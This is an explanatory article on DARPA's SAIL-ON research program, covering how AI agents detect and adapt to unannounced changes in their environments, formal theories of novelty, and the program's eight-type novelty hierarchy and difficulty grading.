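# DARPA's SAIL-ON program and research on AI agents facing open-world novelty

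## What SAIL-ON set out to do

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran the SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) research program from 2019 to 2023. DARPA wanted to know whether an AI agent can notice an unannounced change in its world and recover without retraining. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as winning a game or reaching a destination.

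Suppose a program plays poker well, but partway through a session sevens become wild, so that a player may count a seven as any other card. Nobody tells the program, and it starts losing hands that it rated as near-certain wins. Bad runs happen by chance, so the program has to judge whether its losses go beyond bad luck. If they do, it has to work out that the winners of the surprising hands held sevens. Then it has to keep the sevens it used to throw away and bet less on a pair of aces, because opponents now have more ways to beat that pair. If the program needs a million hands to adapt, it has failed for practical purposes.

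The example of the sevens comes from DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the solicitation (number HR001119S0038) in which the agency invited research proposals in March 2019. DARPA used the example to explain how it planned to measure success. Evaluators would track whether the agent had correctly identified a change, and how effectively it played, by the number of hands played since the change.

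DARPA defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment ...". For a given agent, these are the assumptions in its model of its world. A table of hand rankings is an explicit assumption. Implicit assumptions are harder to list. For example, a chess program that loops over eight columns assumes an eight-column board, though its programmer may never have thought of it that way. The definition makes novelty relative to the agent, so wild sevens are not novel for a program whose designers included wild-card games. An open world is a setting in which changes can occur that neither the agent nor its designers anticipated.

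DARPA's interest was military. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper led from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, recalls NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced pilots to fly higher than planned, which made targets hard to find, and people had to solve that problem on the spot. The paper contrasts this with a simulated mission in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store near two missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles have their usual range. When their range increases, they shoot the jet down, and the agent, which does not recognize that anything has changed, keeps sending aircraft that are shot down too.

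### Why DARPA thought existing methods fell short

In the solicitation, DARPA argues against existing methods in about a page, giving most of them a sentence or two. Expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists, failed partly because they were brittle and partly because updating the rules as the world changed cost too much. Researchers had designed case-based reasoning to adapt old solutions to new situations, but in practice the systems retrieved a similar old case and skipped the adaptation. Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task to help with another, needs careful engineering before deployment and does not happen while the system is in use. Ted Senator, the program's founding manager, had led research programs in transfer learning before he joined DARPA's Defense Sciences Office in August 2018, according to his official DARPA biography, *Mr.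 Ted Senator*.

Among its complaints about newer methods, DARPA objected that deep learning is highly sensitive to examples that differ imperceptibly from familiar ones. That is a real weakness, but it differs from the poker problem because a picture with a few altered pixels still shows the same object, and the task has not changed. DARPA's remark about AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, and Libratus, a poker program, is more relevant. Such systems generate enormous amounts of training data, but the inputs, outputs and rules stay fixed throughout training. DARPA objected that nothing in this training prepares them for a different game, though it did not dispute how well they play.

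Senator made the same point in DARPA's 2019 announcement of the program, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*. He asked whether a chess program would know if, mid-game, the board grew, rooks started to move like bishops, or the goal became capturing all the opponent's pawns. Even when the rules stay the same, an opponent can play in ways the program's training never covered. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective that Senator co-wrote, gives the example of cyclic attacks, a style of play that exposes weaknesses in strong Go programs.

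Self-driving cars do learn to handle rare events, but DARPA said they do so by retraining on many miles of driving in which those events occur. In the announcement, Senator argued that collecting millions of miles of comparable data would be impractical for military vehicles driving off-road in hostile territory, and even more so for autonomous systems in the air or at sea.

DARPA also criticized how researchers tested their systems. Researchers usually created the novelties for testing their own systems, so they knew what was coming, and the field had no systematic way to measure how novel a change was. The nearest existing work was open-set classification, in which a program that sorts images into known classes must also recognize when an image belongs to none of them. DARPA granted that these techniques were reasonably accurate on well-defined tasks, such as noticing letters among images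 of digits. The techniques did not cover changes of environment, task or goal in the middle of an activity.

### Goals and organization

DARPA set three goals: to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, to create AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in open worlds, and to demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains, one of them military. A domain is a self-contained task world, such as a board game, a video game or an image-recognition task. For the first goal, DARPA hoped to arrive at an accepted theory of novelty, with measures of how much difficulty each kind causes an AI system. DARPA included a draft list of kinds of novelty in its solicitation and invited corrections. The teams eventually settled on the novelty hierarchy, a list of eight types ranging from new objects to new events.

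The work fell to three groups:

- **Evaluation teams** each supplied one or more domains, with novelty generators for them, meaning software that inserts novelties into a domain. The solicitation had planned on a single domain per team. DARPA asked for domains in which a competent AI program already existed, so that there would be a normal level of performance to compare with. It preferred generators that produce unpredictable changes over ones that pick from a long prepared list.
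- **Agent teams** built the agents, by whatever method they liked. DARPA required tests of every agent in more than one domain, because it wanted general techniques and not a clever fix for Monopoly.
- **A government team**, which DARPA planned to draw from government laboratories and federally funded research centers, was to check the agents independently and run a final test on a military application.

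In its solicitation, DARPA accepted that some agents might need hints from the novelty generator, such as being told that a change had occurred or which level of the hierarchy it belonged to. It asked proposers to explain how they would reduce or eliminate that need. The principle that agent builders must not see the test novelties in advance nonetheless later became central to the program, and Holder and colleagues describe a "firewall" between evaluators and agent designers.

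The schedule began with an 18-month phase for infrastructure and initial capabilities, followed by two optional 12-month phases for harder novelties and the military evaluation. The government team was to help choose the military application in the first phase, build a novelty generator for it in the second and run the test in the third. Work began in November 2019, according to *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020), a University of Southern California article, so the full 42 months would have ended in the spring of 2023. The university and its partner, Purdue, started with $1.2 million from DARPA. The demands on agents grew with each phase, and by the end, Holder and colleagues report, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains plus the military one.

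Ten agent teams and six evaluation teams took part. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) lists sixteen organizations in its acknowledgments as contributors to the novelty hierarchy, which is consistent with that count. Washington State University, the Australian National University, the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Southern California worked on evaluation. The agent builders included Tufts University, the research laboratory Xerox PARC, and two companies, Charles River Analytics and Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT).

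The domains were Angry Birds, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Minecraft, Monopoly, the shooter game ViZDoom, image recognition, activity recognition and a separate military simulation.

### World models, planners and learners

Most of the agents in these domains rely on a world model, an internal account of what the world contains and how it behaves. Engineers can write the model by hand, or the agent can learn it from data. Chadwick and colleagues point out that both kinds have gaps. A hand-written model covers only what its engineers knew about and considered important, and a learned one reflects what was in its training data.

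Symbolic planners use the hand-written kind. A planner is a program that computes a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal, and it works from a planning domain model, a written description of the available actions, their preconditions and their effects. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) gives a standard formal version. The agent knows a set of entities $\mathcal{E}$, a set of predicates $\mathcal{F}$ (statements about entities that can be true or false) and a set of operators $\mathcal{O}$. Each operator $o_i$ has preconditions $\psi_i$, which must hold before the agent executes it, and effects $\omega_i$, which hold afterwards. A planning task adds starting states $s_0$ and goal states $s_g$:

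$$T = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{O}, s_0, s_g)$$

A solution is a plan, an ordered list of operators $[o_1, \dots, o_n]$ that takes the agent from start to goal.

*Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) gives a small example of how a novelty can make a plan fail. A robot stands in a row of grid cells and must turn on a light at the far end. Its model contains operators for moving left, moving right and switching on the light from the correct cell, so the plan is to move right until it reaches that cell and then flip the switch. At deployment there is a door in the row. The model has no entity for a door and no precondition that a door be open, so the planner keeps producing the same plan, which fails at the door. The robot could get through by combining low-level movements, but it has no operator for that. The agent can still learn something from the failure, because its model predicted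 that the robot would be in the next cell, and the mismatch shows roughly where the model is wrong.

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error and the rewards it receives to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in different situations. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) distinguishes model-free methods, which learn the policy directly, from model-based methods, which also use a model of how the world moves from one state to the next. When the world changes, a model-based agent can detect the change by comparing its predictions with what happens, much as a planner can, while a model-free agent must rely mainly on the drop in its rewards.

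### Detection, characterization and accommodation

SAIL-ON divided the handling of novelty into three parts. Detection is the agent's report that its world has changed. Characterization is its account of what has changed. Accommodation is a change in the agent's model or behavior that restores or improves its performance. Senator's announcement had a fourth step, updating the world model after the agent has adapted, which this scheme includes in accommodation.

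An agent can miss a real change or react to a difference that doesn't matter. The agent in the missile example made the first mistake. Doctor and colleagues describe the second in an underwater vehicle whose planning software had worked well in simulation. At sea its sensors were noisy, and the software replanned constantly because it treated every small discrepancy as a meaningful change. A robot that does this can freeze, drift off course and lose contact with its operators. The engineers fixed the problem by grouping similar sensor readings, so that minor variation no longer counted as a change of state.

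An agent can also detect a change but misidentify its cause. Mayank Kejriwal, who led the Monopoly team, told Baker about a security system that protected an online retailer from cyberattacks. When the pandemic set off panic-buying of toilet paper, the system detected the unusual surge in orders but treated it as an attack and blocked genuine customers.

Accommodation sometimes means doing very little. In *OpenMIND*, which presents SIFT's planning agent, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues divide novelties into opportunities, impediments and irrelevancies. In their Minecraft-like domain, an axe reduces the effort of cutting trees into logs, but crafting one takes more effort than it saves in a single game. An agent should therefore use an axe if it already has one, but ignore the recipe if it doesn't.

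The three parts do not have to come in order, or all be present. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* notes that an agent can adapt without explicitly detecting or characterizing the novelty, and the program's evaluations later supported this.

### What separates the problem from ordinary learning and retraining

Pat Langley, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, stated the task most precisely in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019). He starts with an agent that already performs acceptably in a range of environments. The agent then gets limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade its performance. It has to find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will make its performance acceptable again. Langley argued that this requires four components: one that performs the task, one that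 monitors for anomalies, one that diagnoses their causes and one that repairs the faulty piece of knowledge.

This differs from learning a task from scratch. Musliner and colleagues wrote, "Not a tabula rasa problem, not pure RL from scratch." Langley argued that a change usually affects only some aspects of the environment, so most of what the agent knows remains true, and discarding it would waste time the agent does not have. Changes may also recur, and the agent would then have to start over each time. Reinforcement learning could in principle relearn everything, but it typically needs millions of runs, which is impractical for a physical machine without a simulator. Langley also assumed that the changes last. For example, a vehicle needs a new model of the water if there is a permanent current, but only a correction at the controls if a gust of wind briefly pushes it off course.

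In an open world as SAIL-ON understood it, an agent must recognize a change and adapt to it by itself, in real time. Holder and colleagues contrast this with self-driving cars, where a fleet collects data, engineers retrain the software, and the cars receive a new version.

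## Formal definitions of novelty

DARPA defined novelty by the assumptions in an agent's model, but an evaluator cannot always read those assumptions. A neural network contains no list of them, and a planner's written model omits any that nobody thought to write down. Several groups in the program therefore looked for a more exact definition. They first had to decide what something must be compared with to count as new. As Chadwick and colleagues put it, things are novel only in comparison with experience, ground truth or memory.

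Suppose an enemy swaps its missiles for longer-range ones that look identical on radar. The world has changed, but a jet's sensors register nothing unusual until a missile arrives from beyond the old missiles' range. If instead a faulty sensor shows a missile site where there is none, the jet receives a new observation of an unchanged world. An agent that keeps no record of its first encounter with the longer-range missile is just as unprepared for the second.

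In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) define novelty relative to the agent's own knowledge. Something is novel to an agent if the agent can neither recall it nor derive it from what it knows. If deriving it would take far more time than the agent has, it is novel in practice. They warn designers to keep in mind whose novelty they are testing, "the agent's or ours?", because designers tend to assume that anything missing from the training data will look new to the agent.

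*RAPid-Learn* uses a narrower definition suited to symbolic planners. It defines novelty as entities, predicates, states and operators that are outside the agent's knowledge and that halt its plan. Evaluators can check this easily, but the definition excludes harmless changes and shortcuts the agent could have used.

### Langley's classes of change

Langley started with the environment, which he described separately from the agent's model of it. He considered sudden, lasting changes to the environment and required the agent to revise its knowledge faster than these changes occur.

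He divided an environment into four parts, each with its own class of transformation:

- Spatio-temporal transformations alter the setting. The space grows or shrinks, a water current reverses, or viscosity that used to be constant starts to vary from place to place.
- Structural transformations add or remove categories of object, or change their attributes. They also cover the contents of other agents' minds, such as whom they regard as an ally.
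- Process transformations introduce or remove mechanisms, such as hailstorms or the ability to jump, or change a parameter such as turning speed.
- Constraint transformations change the laws that govern everything else, such as the temperature at which a reaction starts. Other agents' goals and social norms belong here too.

Langley matched these parts to the nine kinds of novelty in DARPA's early list. From the scheme, he hypothesized that agents would recover more easily from changes to structures than from changes to processes. He also hypothesized that a global change, such as thicker water everywhere, would hurt performance more than a local one, but that agents would recover from it faster because it gives them more data to learn from. Other researchers have used a language of transformations to define the program's eventual eight types.

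Langley offered no formal notation, though he said a full theory would need one. His classes also describe changes to the environment, whether or not they affect the agent. He acknowledged that recoloring the landscape may have no effect on an agent that collects objects.

### The framework of Boult and colleagues

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues from nine institutions, most of them in the program, tried to connect the environment's side of novelty to the agent's in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, presented at a 2021 AI conference. They objected to any theory that works by generating changes, including Langley's. They argued that a fixed set of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world, so such a theory must be incomplete, though they granted that a generative theory can be consistent with theirs. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to every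 novelty generator, and SAIL-ON needed generators to run its tests. In practice, a test stays open because the agent's builders don't know which changes it includes.

Their own framework supplies functions for judging whether a given state is novel, with no recipe for producing one. It has these parts:

1. The world state $w_t$ is a list of numbers describing everything relevant at time $t$. The set of possible world states is the world space.
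2. The perceptual operator $P$ turns the world state into an observation, $x_t = P(w_t)$, which usually contains fewer numbers. Sensors and any processing of their signals belong to $P$. The possible observations make up the observation space.
3. The agent combines the observation with its internal state to reach a new internal state and choose an action. Some internal states amount to the judgment "this is new".
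4. The experience tensor $E_t$ is a record of every world state the agent has been through. It is not the agent's memory, and only an all-knowing evaluator, whom Boult and colleagues call an oracle, can consult it.
5. Two dissimilarity functions, $D_w$ for the world and $D_o$ for observations, measure how far apart two states are for the purposes of the task. Each has a threshold, $\delta_w$ or $\delta_o$.

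A state $\check{w}$ is a world novelty if it differs by more than the threshold from everything in the record:

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

It is an observation novelty if the same holds for $D_o$ and $\delta_o$. It is an agent novelty if the agent cannot match the observation to any state it knows, or enters one of the states it uses to mark something as new. A new object that the agent confidently mistakes for a familiar one is therefore not an agent novelty.

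This definition judges novelty against experience, whereas DARPA's used the agent's assumptions, so the two can classify the same event differently. If programmers give a poker agent the rules for wild cards but it has never played a hand with them, its first wild seven violates no assumption. It can still be a world novelty, because the record of experience contains no such hand.

The three judgments combine into named types, shown here with a cart that must balance a pole.

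| Type | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Yes | Yes | Yes | The cart's motor weakens and the agent reports a change |
| Imperceptible | Yes | No | Either | A second cart, which the agent cannot see and which touches nothing, gets heavier |
| Faux | No | At least one of the two | At least one of the two | A transmission error garbles a familiar scene |
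| Ignored | At least one of the two | At least one of the two | No | The motor weakens and the agent carries on as before |

Boult and colleagues also use regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action available, to judge whether a novelty matters. World regret takes the whole world state into account, while observation regret considers only what the agent could have observed. They call a world novelty managed if it causes almost no regret.

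Boult and colleagues use "nuisance novelty" differently, to mean a novelty for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly. Suppose an evaluator deducts points from agents that fail to report a change in the invisible second cart. The evaluator, with full knowledge of the world, counts this as a mistake, but the agents could not have observed anything that revealed the change. They advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring.

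Other researchers in the program use the term more loosely, for a change that an agent can detect but that does not matter to the task. Chadwick and colleagues use it this way, as does *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021). In the original framework, such a change is a managed novelty. The evaluators sort novelties more simply, by their effect on the task, into bonus, hazard and neutral.

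### A worked example: doubling gravity

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right every 0.02 seconds. It fails if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center. The world state includes gravity (9.8), the masses, the pole's length, the strength of a push (10) and any steady sideways force on the cart (normally 0). The perceptual operator passes on only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

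Suppose gravity doubles. No single observation looks new, because the agent has often seen a pole leaning by 3 degrees. Only what happens next is different. Boult and colleagues therefore compare worlds by prediction. They place the old world $w$ and the new world $\check{w}$ in the same observed state $\check{x}_t$, apply the action $a^*_t$ that would be best in the old world, and take the squared difference between the observations that follow. Then they average over the states the agent meets in the new world:

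$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert P(T(M(w, \check{x}_t), a^*_t)) - P(T(M(\check{w}, \check{x}_t), a^*_t)) \right\rVert^2\right]$$

$T$ is the physics that moves the world forward one step. $M$ sets the visible part of a world to the given observation and does not change the hidden part, which includes gravity.

For a pole leaning 3 degrees, the simulator's standard equations give a difference in angular velocity of about 0.0165 radians per second (just under one degree per second) after one step. The square of this difference is about 0.00027. For an upright pole the difference is zero, because gravity does not turn a vertical pole. An agent that balances well therefore sees less evidence of the change than one that balances poorly.

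Whether doubled gravity counts as an observation novelty depends on the threshold. If the average discrepancy were 0.00027, doubled gravity would count at a threshold of 0.0001 but not at 0.001. The units also matter, because the same discrepancy comes to about 0.9 when angular velocity is in degrees per second.

Boult and colleagues were surprised to find that reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push strength did not lower the score of a near-optimal pole-balancing agent that never adapted. This is probably because one push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 17 degrees per second, much more than the error from gravity, so an agent with the wrong value for gravity still pushes in the right direction. Such a change is a managed novelty, which is classed as unanimous if the agent reports it and ignored if it does not.

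A steady sideways force is different because it changes which way the agent should push. The agent's score fell further as the force grew, and once the force exceeded the strength of a push, no agent could keep the pole up. Oddly, this hopeless situation counts as managed under the definition. Regret measures how much better the agent could have done by choosing differently, not how much harm occurred, so it is close to zero when every available action leads to failure.

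### What the framework leaves to its user

The framework separates what an evaluator knows from what an agent could know, so an agent should not be blamed for missing a change it could not perceive. It also yields the testable prediction that novelties will be harder to handle when the world and observation dissimilarities disagree.

But the user has to supply the world description, the perceptual operator, both dissimilarity functions, the thresholds and the measure of regret. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that every set of choices gives a different theory, and that any task has infinitely many possible theories. The measure for CartPole requires an optimal agent for the old world. Where none exists, they allow an arbitrary reference agent, so the result depends on which one the evaluator picks.

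A missile example from Chadwick and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. An agent's model puts the maximum range at 50 km, and a missile flies 51 km. They say this is technically a novelty but probably a nuisance, since small variations are normal. A threshold of 2 km would exclude it. Yet the extra kilometer could let the missile hit a jet passing 50.5 km from the launcher, though it would make no difference to a jet that stays 60 km away. In the same paper, they propose drawing "easy" range novelties from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 2 km. For an agent that expects 50 km, half of those missiles would fly no farther than expected, and 51 km would be a typical draw.

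Nobody can be sure that a change is harmless before seeing its effect on the task. Boult and colleagues make the same point about regret, which an evaluator assigns after the fact. Slides from VPLOW, a workshop on open-world vision, similarly describe detection as "not inherently useful by itself" because an agent has to characterize a novelty and estimate the regret before it can tell whether the novelty is a nuisance or something it must deal with.

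The program's Novelty Working Group accepted that each domain needs its own theory. The group's book, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2024), edited by Boult and Scheirer, has separate chapters on theories for two versions of CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. The editors regard a theory matched to its domain as a better starting point for designing agents. But because the theories differ, a dissimilarity of 0.3 in Monopoly cannot be compared with 0.3 in CartPole. Doctor and colleagues add that neither Langley's framework nor the group's assesses how complex the domain is.

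Two members of the original group later simplified the theory. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, replaced the separate spaces with one reusable component made up of a set of states, a dissimilarity measure and a record of observations. The user still selects the measure. They also described how an agent could judge novelty for itself, by keeping a set of hypotheses about what produces its observations and concluding that it has met something novel when the evidence rules out all of them. With random processes, the user must set one probability for accepting a hypothesis and another for rejecting the whole set, and the agent needs more evidence if the result falls between them. The user therefore still has to choose thresholds, but a probability is easier to interpret than a squared distance.

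### Representation edit distance

Alspector, a colleague of Langley's at the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposed measuring a novelty by how much an agent must change its model to cope with it. His example is a model that predicts where a planet will appear in a telescope. If the planet's light is centered on the predicted spot but unusually spread out, the telescope needs better focus. If the light is centered somewhere else, the model needs a structural change, and the size of that change indicates how hard the adaptation is.

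In theory, the size of a model is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute that in general, so Alspector substituted the length of the model after compression. In its simplest form, the representation edit distance (RED) is

$$\mathrm{RED} = \frac{C_{\text{post}} - C_{\text{pre}}}{C_{\text{post}}}$$

where $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the compressed length of the best model the agent could have built from its training, and $C_{\text{post}}$ is that of a model good enough for the changed world. If the first is 800 bits and the second 1,000, RED is 0.2.

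Subtracting model lengths is only one of the ways Alspector allows for counting edits, and it misses replacements. Changing gravity from 9.8 to 19.6 in a model need not make the model longer. The number of edits also depends on how the agent stores its knowledge, as Alspector acknowledged. A planner might need to change one number for gravity, while a neural network might have to adjust thousands of connection strengths. A novelty that requires only a small edit can still be harmful. The sideways force in CartPole is also a single number, and it ruins the agent's score.

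Alspector did not test the idea, but Solaiman and Bhargava (2022) tried it on the board game in *Measurement of Novelty Difficulty in Monopoly*. They represented the game as a graph of objects, attributes and values, played games with the same random seed before and after a novelty, and counted the edits separating the two graphs at each turn. By this measure, changes to rents and prices were the easiest novelty, changes to the dice were harder, and changes to the positions of locations on the board were the hardest. The counts did not measure adaptation, because the graphs described the state of the game and the agents had learned nothing. They also did not check the ranking against how much each novelty hurt a player. When they trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the graph, its play improved at first but worsened after a few thousand games, and it never settled on a stable representation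 that they could measure.

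## The eight types of novelty and the problem of difficulty

Boult and colleagues judged novelty against an agent's experience, so the same change can be new to one agent and familiar to another. To test many agents on the same changes, SAIL-ON also needed to sort changes in a way that did not depend on the agent. It used the novelty hierarchy, which classifies novelties by the part of the world that changed.

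Every definition in the hierarchy starts with "new classes, attributes, or representations of", followed by a part of the world. A new class is a new kind of thing. A new attribute is a new property of a familiar thing, or a new value of an old property. A new representation encodes the same information differently, for example by counting a chessboard's rows from the other end. The final version follows, with chess examples from Holder and colleagues.

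| Category | Type | What the novelty changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Entities that do not pursue goals | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | Entities that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | The behavior of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static properties of the relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
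| | Interactions | Dynamic properties of behavior that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece removes one of the agent's pieces |
| Complex phenomena | Environments | Elements of the world that do not depend on specific entities | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| | Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
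| | Events | Series of state changes that do not each result directly from an agent's deliberate action | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) reproduces the guidance that the program gave its evaluation teams in January 2022. Under this guidance, a swinging pendulum is not performing an action because it has no goal, but an agent that explores at random has one. The program expected people to disagree about what counts as goal-oriented and told them this was fine. The guidance also says that another object of a familiar kind is not a novelty.

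The chess example for the goals type changes what both players must do to win, but the type is narrower than that suggests. In the solicitation, DARPA proposed counting the moves an agent makes after a chess game's objective changes. The program later focused on the goals of other agents, and Chadwick and colleagues write that changing the tested agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The guidance allowed an exception for domains where a teammate tells the agent about the new goal.

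### How the list changed

DARPA expected errors in its 2019 prototype and warned that levels might be missing, redundant or in the wrong order. It also noted that the list left out other dimensions, such as whether a change is local or global. Proposers who suggested an alternative had to give examples of every level in their own domain and at least one other.

*About Novelty*, an undated web page about a novelty generator, lists ten levels that appear to come from this prototype. Level 0, instances, covers unseen objects of a known kind. Levels 1 to 3 are class, attribute and representation, levels 4 to 6 are relations, interactions and capabilities, and levels 7 to 9 are environment, goals and context. Context means a change in how to interpret a series of actions. Musliner and colleagues still used this numbering in 2021. Their example of level 1 is a new class of item that works as a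 tool. At level 3, the agent perceives familiar items in a transformed way and might respond by trying to rotate a crafting recipe.

The Novelty Working Group later moved class, attribute and representation into a phrase that opens every definition, so a relation or a goal could also have a new attribute. The revised list had no levels for capabilities or context but added levels for agents, actions and events.

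The sixth type changed again in the January 2022 guidance, from "rules" to "environments", though papers published in 2023 still printed the older list. Doctor and colleagues define the rules type by global constraints that affect all entities, such as the Monopoly rule that players cannot spend money they don't have. An environment novelty can affect the whole task space or vary by place and time. This covers wind that blows across part of a map and then dies down, which is hard to describe as a constraint on everything. The change also restored a level from the prototype, which had put changes to a game's rules under interactions.

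### Why the numbers do not rank difficulty

The program scheduled the types roughly in order, with object novelties in the first phase, types 2 to 5 in the second and the complex phenomena in the third. The types progress from single things to combinations of things, and Molineaux and colleagues accept that the higher ones may call for more sophisticated world models. But they say that the list is still called a "hierarchy" for historical reasons and that each type can produce novelties of varying difficulty. Chadwick and colleagues likewise warn that a higher level is not necessarily harder to detect, characterize or accommodate.

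In the chess examples, an extra column is a type 1 novelty, and it can break a program written for eight columns. A slower opponent is a type 3 novelty, but a program that ignores the opponent's clock will play exactly as before.

### A formal version of the types

The informal definitions were so ambiguous that the groups generating novelties followed different standards. Molineaux and colleagues therefore defined each type by the changes an evaluator makes to an environment. They define a novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has seen, so agents with different histories can face the same novelty.

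They describe an environment in two parts:

- **The domain** describes how the world works. It contains types of things, functions that record facts about them (such as a cart's velocity), and the actions available to agents. It also contains events, which are instantaneous changes that no agent chooses, and processes, which are continuous changes.
- **The scenario generator** produces starting situations by drawing objects and values from specified distributions. It also holds the formula that scores each agent.

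R-transformations change the domain, for example by removing a precondition from an action. T-transformations change the scenario generator, for example by doubling the blocks' starting speed. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 R-transformations and a smaller set of T-transformations in a language called T-SAL, which builds on PDDL, the standard family of languages for modeling planning domains.

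Each type of novelty then becomes a yes-or-no test on a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{t}$ applied to a domain $d$. In simplified form, the test for a relation novelty is

$$\mathrm{Relation}(\mathbf{t}, d) \iff \exists f:\ \mathrm{Changed}(f, \mathbf{t}) \wedge |\mathrm{Entities}(f)| > 1 \wedge \mathrm{Static}(f, d_T)$$

where $d_T$ is the domain after the transformations. There must be a function $f$ that meets three conditions:

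1. The transformations create $f$, change the distribution of its starting values, or add it to or remove it from the conditions for an action or process.
2. $f$ relates at least two entities, which can be objects or agents.
3. $f$ is static, so no action, event or process in the new domain changes its value.

The verbal definition also requires $f$ to be relevant, which generally means that a condition for some action, event or process depends on it, or that an agent's score does. For example, a new color that affects nothing would not be relevant.

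Their example is a version of CartPole with several carts and some loose blocks. The transformation sets a random minimum distance between 0 and 1 for each pair of block and cart, and stops agents from pushing the cart closer to the block than that. This distance is a new function that relates a block to a cart, and nothing in the world changes it, so this is a relation novelty. For an interaction novelty, an action must change a relationship between entities. In their example, agents gain the ability to switch to a nearby cart, so an action can now change which agent controls which cart.

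Environment and event novelties differ in whether an agent can influence what triggers the change. A gravitational jolt that tilts every pole once every 20 time units, whatever the agents do, is an environment novelty. An anomaly that pulls only on moving carts is an event novelty, because an agent can escape it by keeping still. In the chess examples, the pieces' forward move every three turns is an environment novelty because it happens regardless of how anyone plays, while a piece's return from capture is an event novelty because a player must first capture it.

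T-SAL cannot describe what an agent can observe, which Molineaux and colleagues call a known failing. It therefore cannot represent a robot losing its GPS signal, or a recipe that appears rotated only because the agent's view of it has turned.

### Changes that fit several types

The program intended the types to be mutually exclusive, but the formal tests overlap. The minimum-distance example also passes the test for object novelty, which accepts any new, relevant function that takes an object as an argument. The test for goals is broader than the guidance, because any replacement of the scoring formula passes, even one that changes the tested agent's own objective.

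The formal definitions can also contradict the program's examples. The hierarchy lists swapping rooks and bishops as a relation novelty, but the position of a chess piece is not static, since players change it by moving. Under Molineaux and colleagues' verbal definitions, the swap is an object novelty because it changes the starting values of objects.

Chadwick and colleagues assign each novelty to the type that fits best, and some of their choices are close. In their simulated attack on an ammunition store, missile launchers that become mobile are an action novelty, but launchers that move toward the jet are an interaction novelty. A broken sensor is a relation novelty if it sends no data and an interaction novelty if it sends false data. Extra launchers are an agent novelty, while an enemy jet that arrives midway is an event novelty. The last choice is odd because an event is supposed to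 be a change that no agent deliberately causes, and the enemy jet presumably arrives on purpose.

Molineaux and colleagues report that a novelty's type has sometimes depended on how people described the environment. They add that an agent with its own learned description might classify a novelty differently from a human observer. This affects how to judge agents because, according to Holder and colleagues, the program expected agents in the final phase to characterize novelties by their place in the hierarchy. An agent could give the "wrong" type and still have an accurate model of what had changed.

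### Easy, medium and hard

The teams also graded the novelties within each type as easy, medium or hard, but accounts differ on what the grades meant. Doctor and colleagues say the grades referred to both detection and accommodation. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper by an overlapping group, mentions only accommodation. A single grade cannot always describe both. An agent that expects missiles to fly 50 km will notice a 60 km flight more easily than a 51 km one, but will need a longer detour to stay safe.

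For missile range, Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing medium novelties from a normal distribution with a mean of 55 km and a standard deviation of 2.5 km, and hard ones from a distribution with a mean of 60 km and a standard deviation of 3 km. The two distributions overlap, so a medium missile would outrange a hard one in about one in ten random pairings. Other teams used uniform distributions to keep the grades from overlapping, or one fixed value for each grade.

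All these schemes grade a novelty by the size of the change, on the assumption that bigger changes are harder. That assumption is weak. In CartPole, for example, a steady sideways force lowers an agent's score far more than a change in gravity does.

In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2023) calculated in advance how hard a narrow class of changes would be to detect. They used Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds at pigs sheltered by structures. The novel objects looked normal but had a different physical property, such as mass or friction. For each level, the method identifies which objects a bird can hit, which others would then move, and whether that movement would reveal the change. For example, altered sliding friction shows when a block slides but not when it falls. If no shot can make a novel object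 move in a revealing way, no agent can detect the novelty. The same change can therefore be easy to detect in one level and impossible in another.

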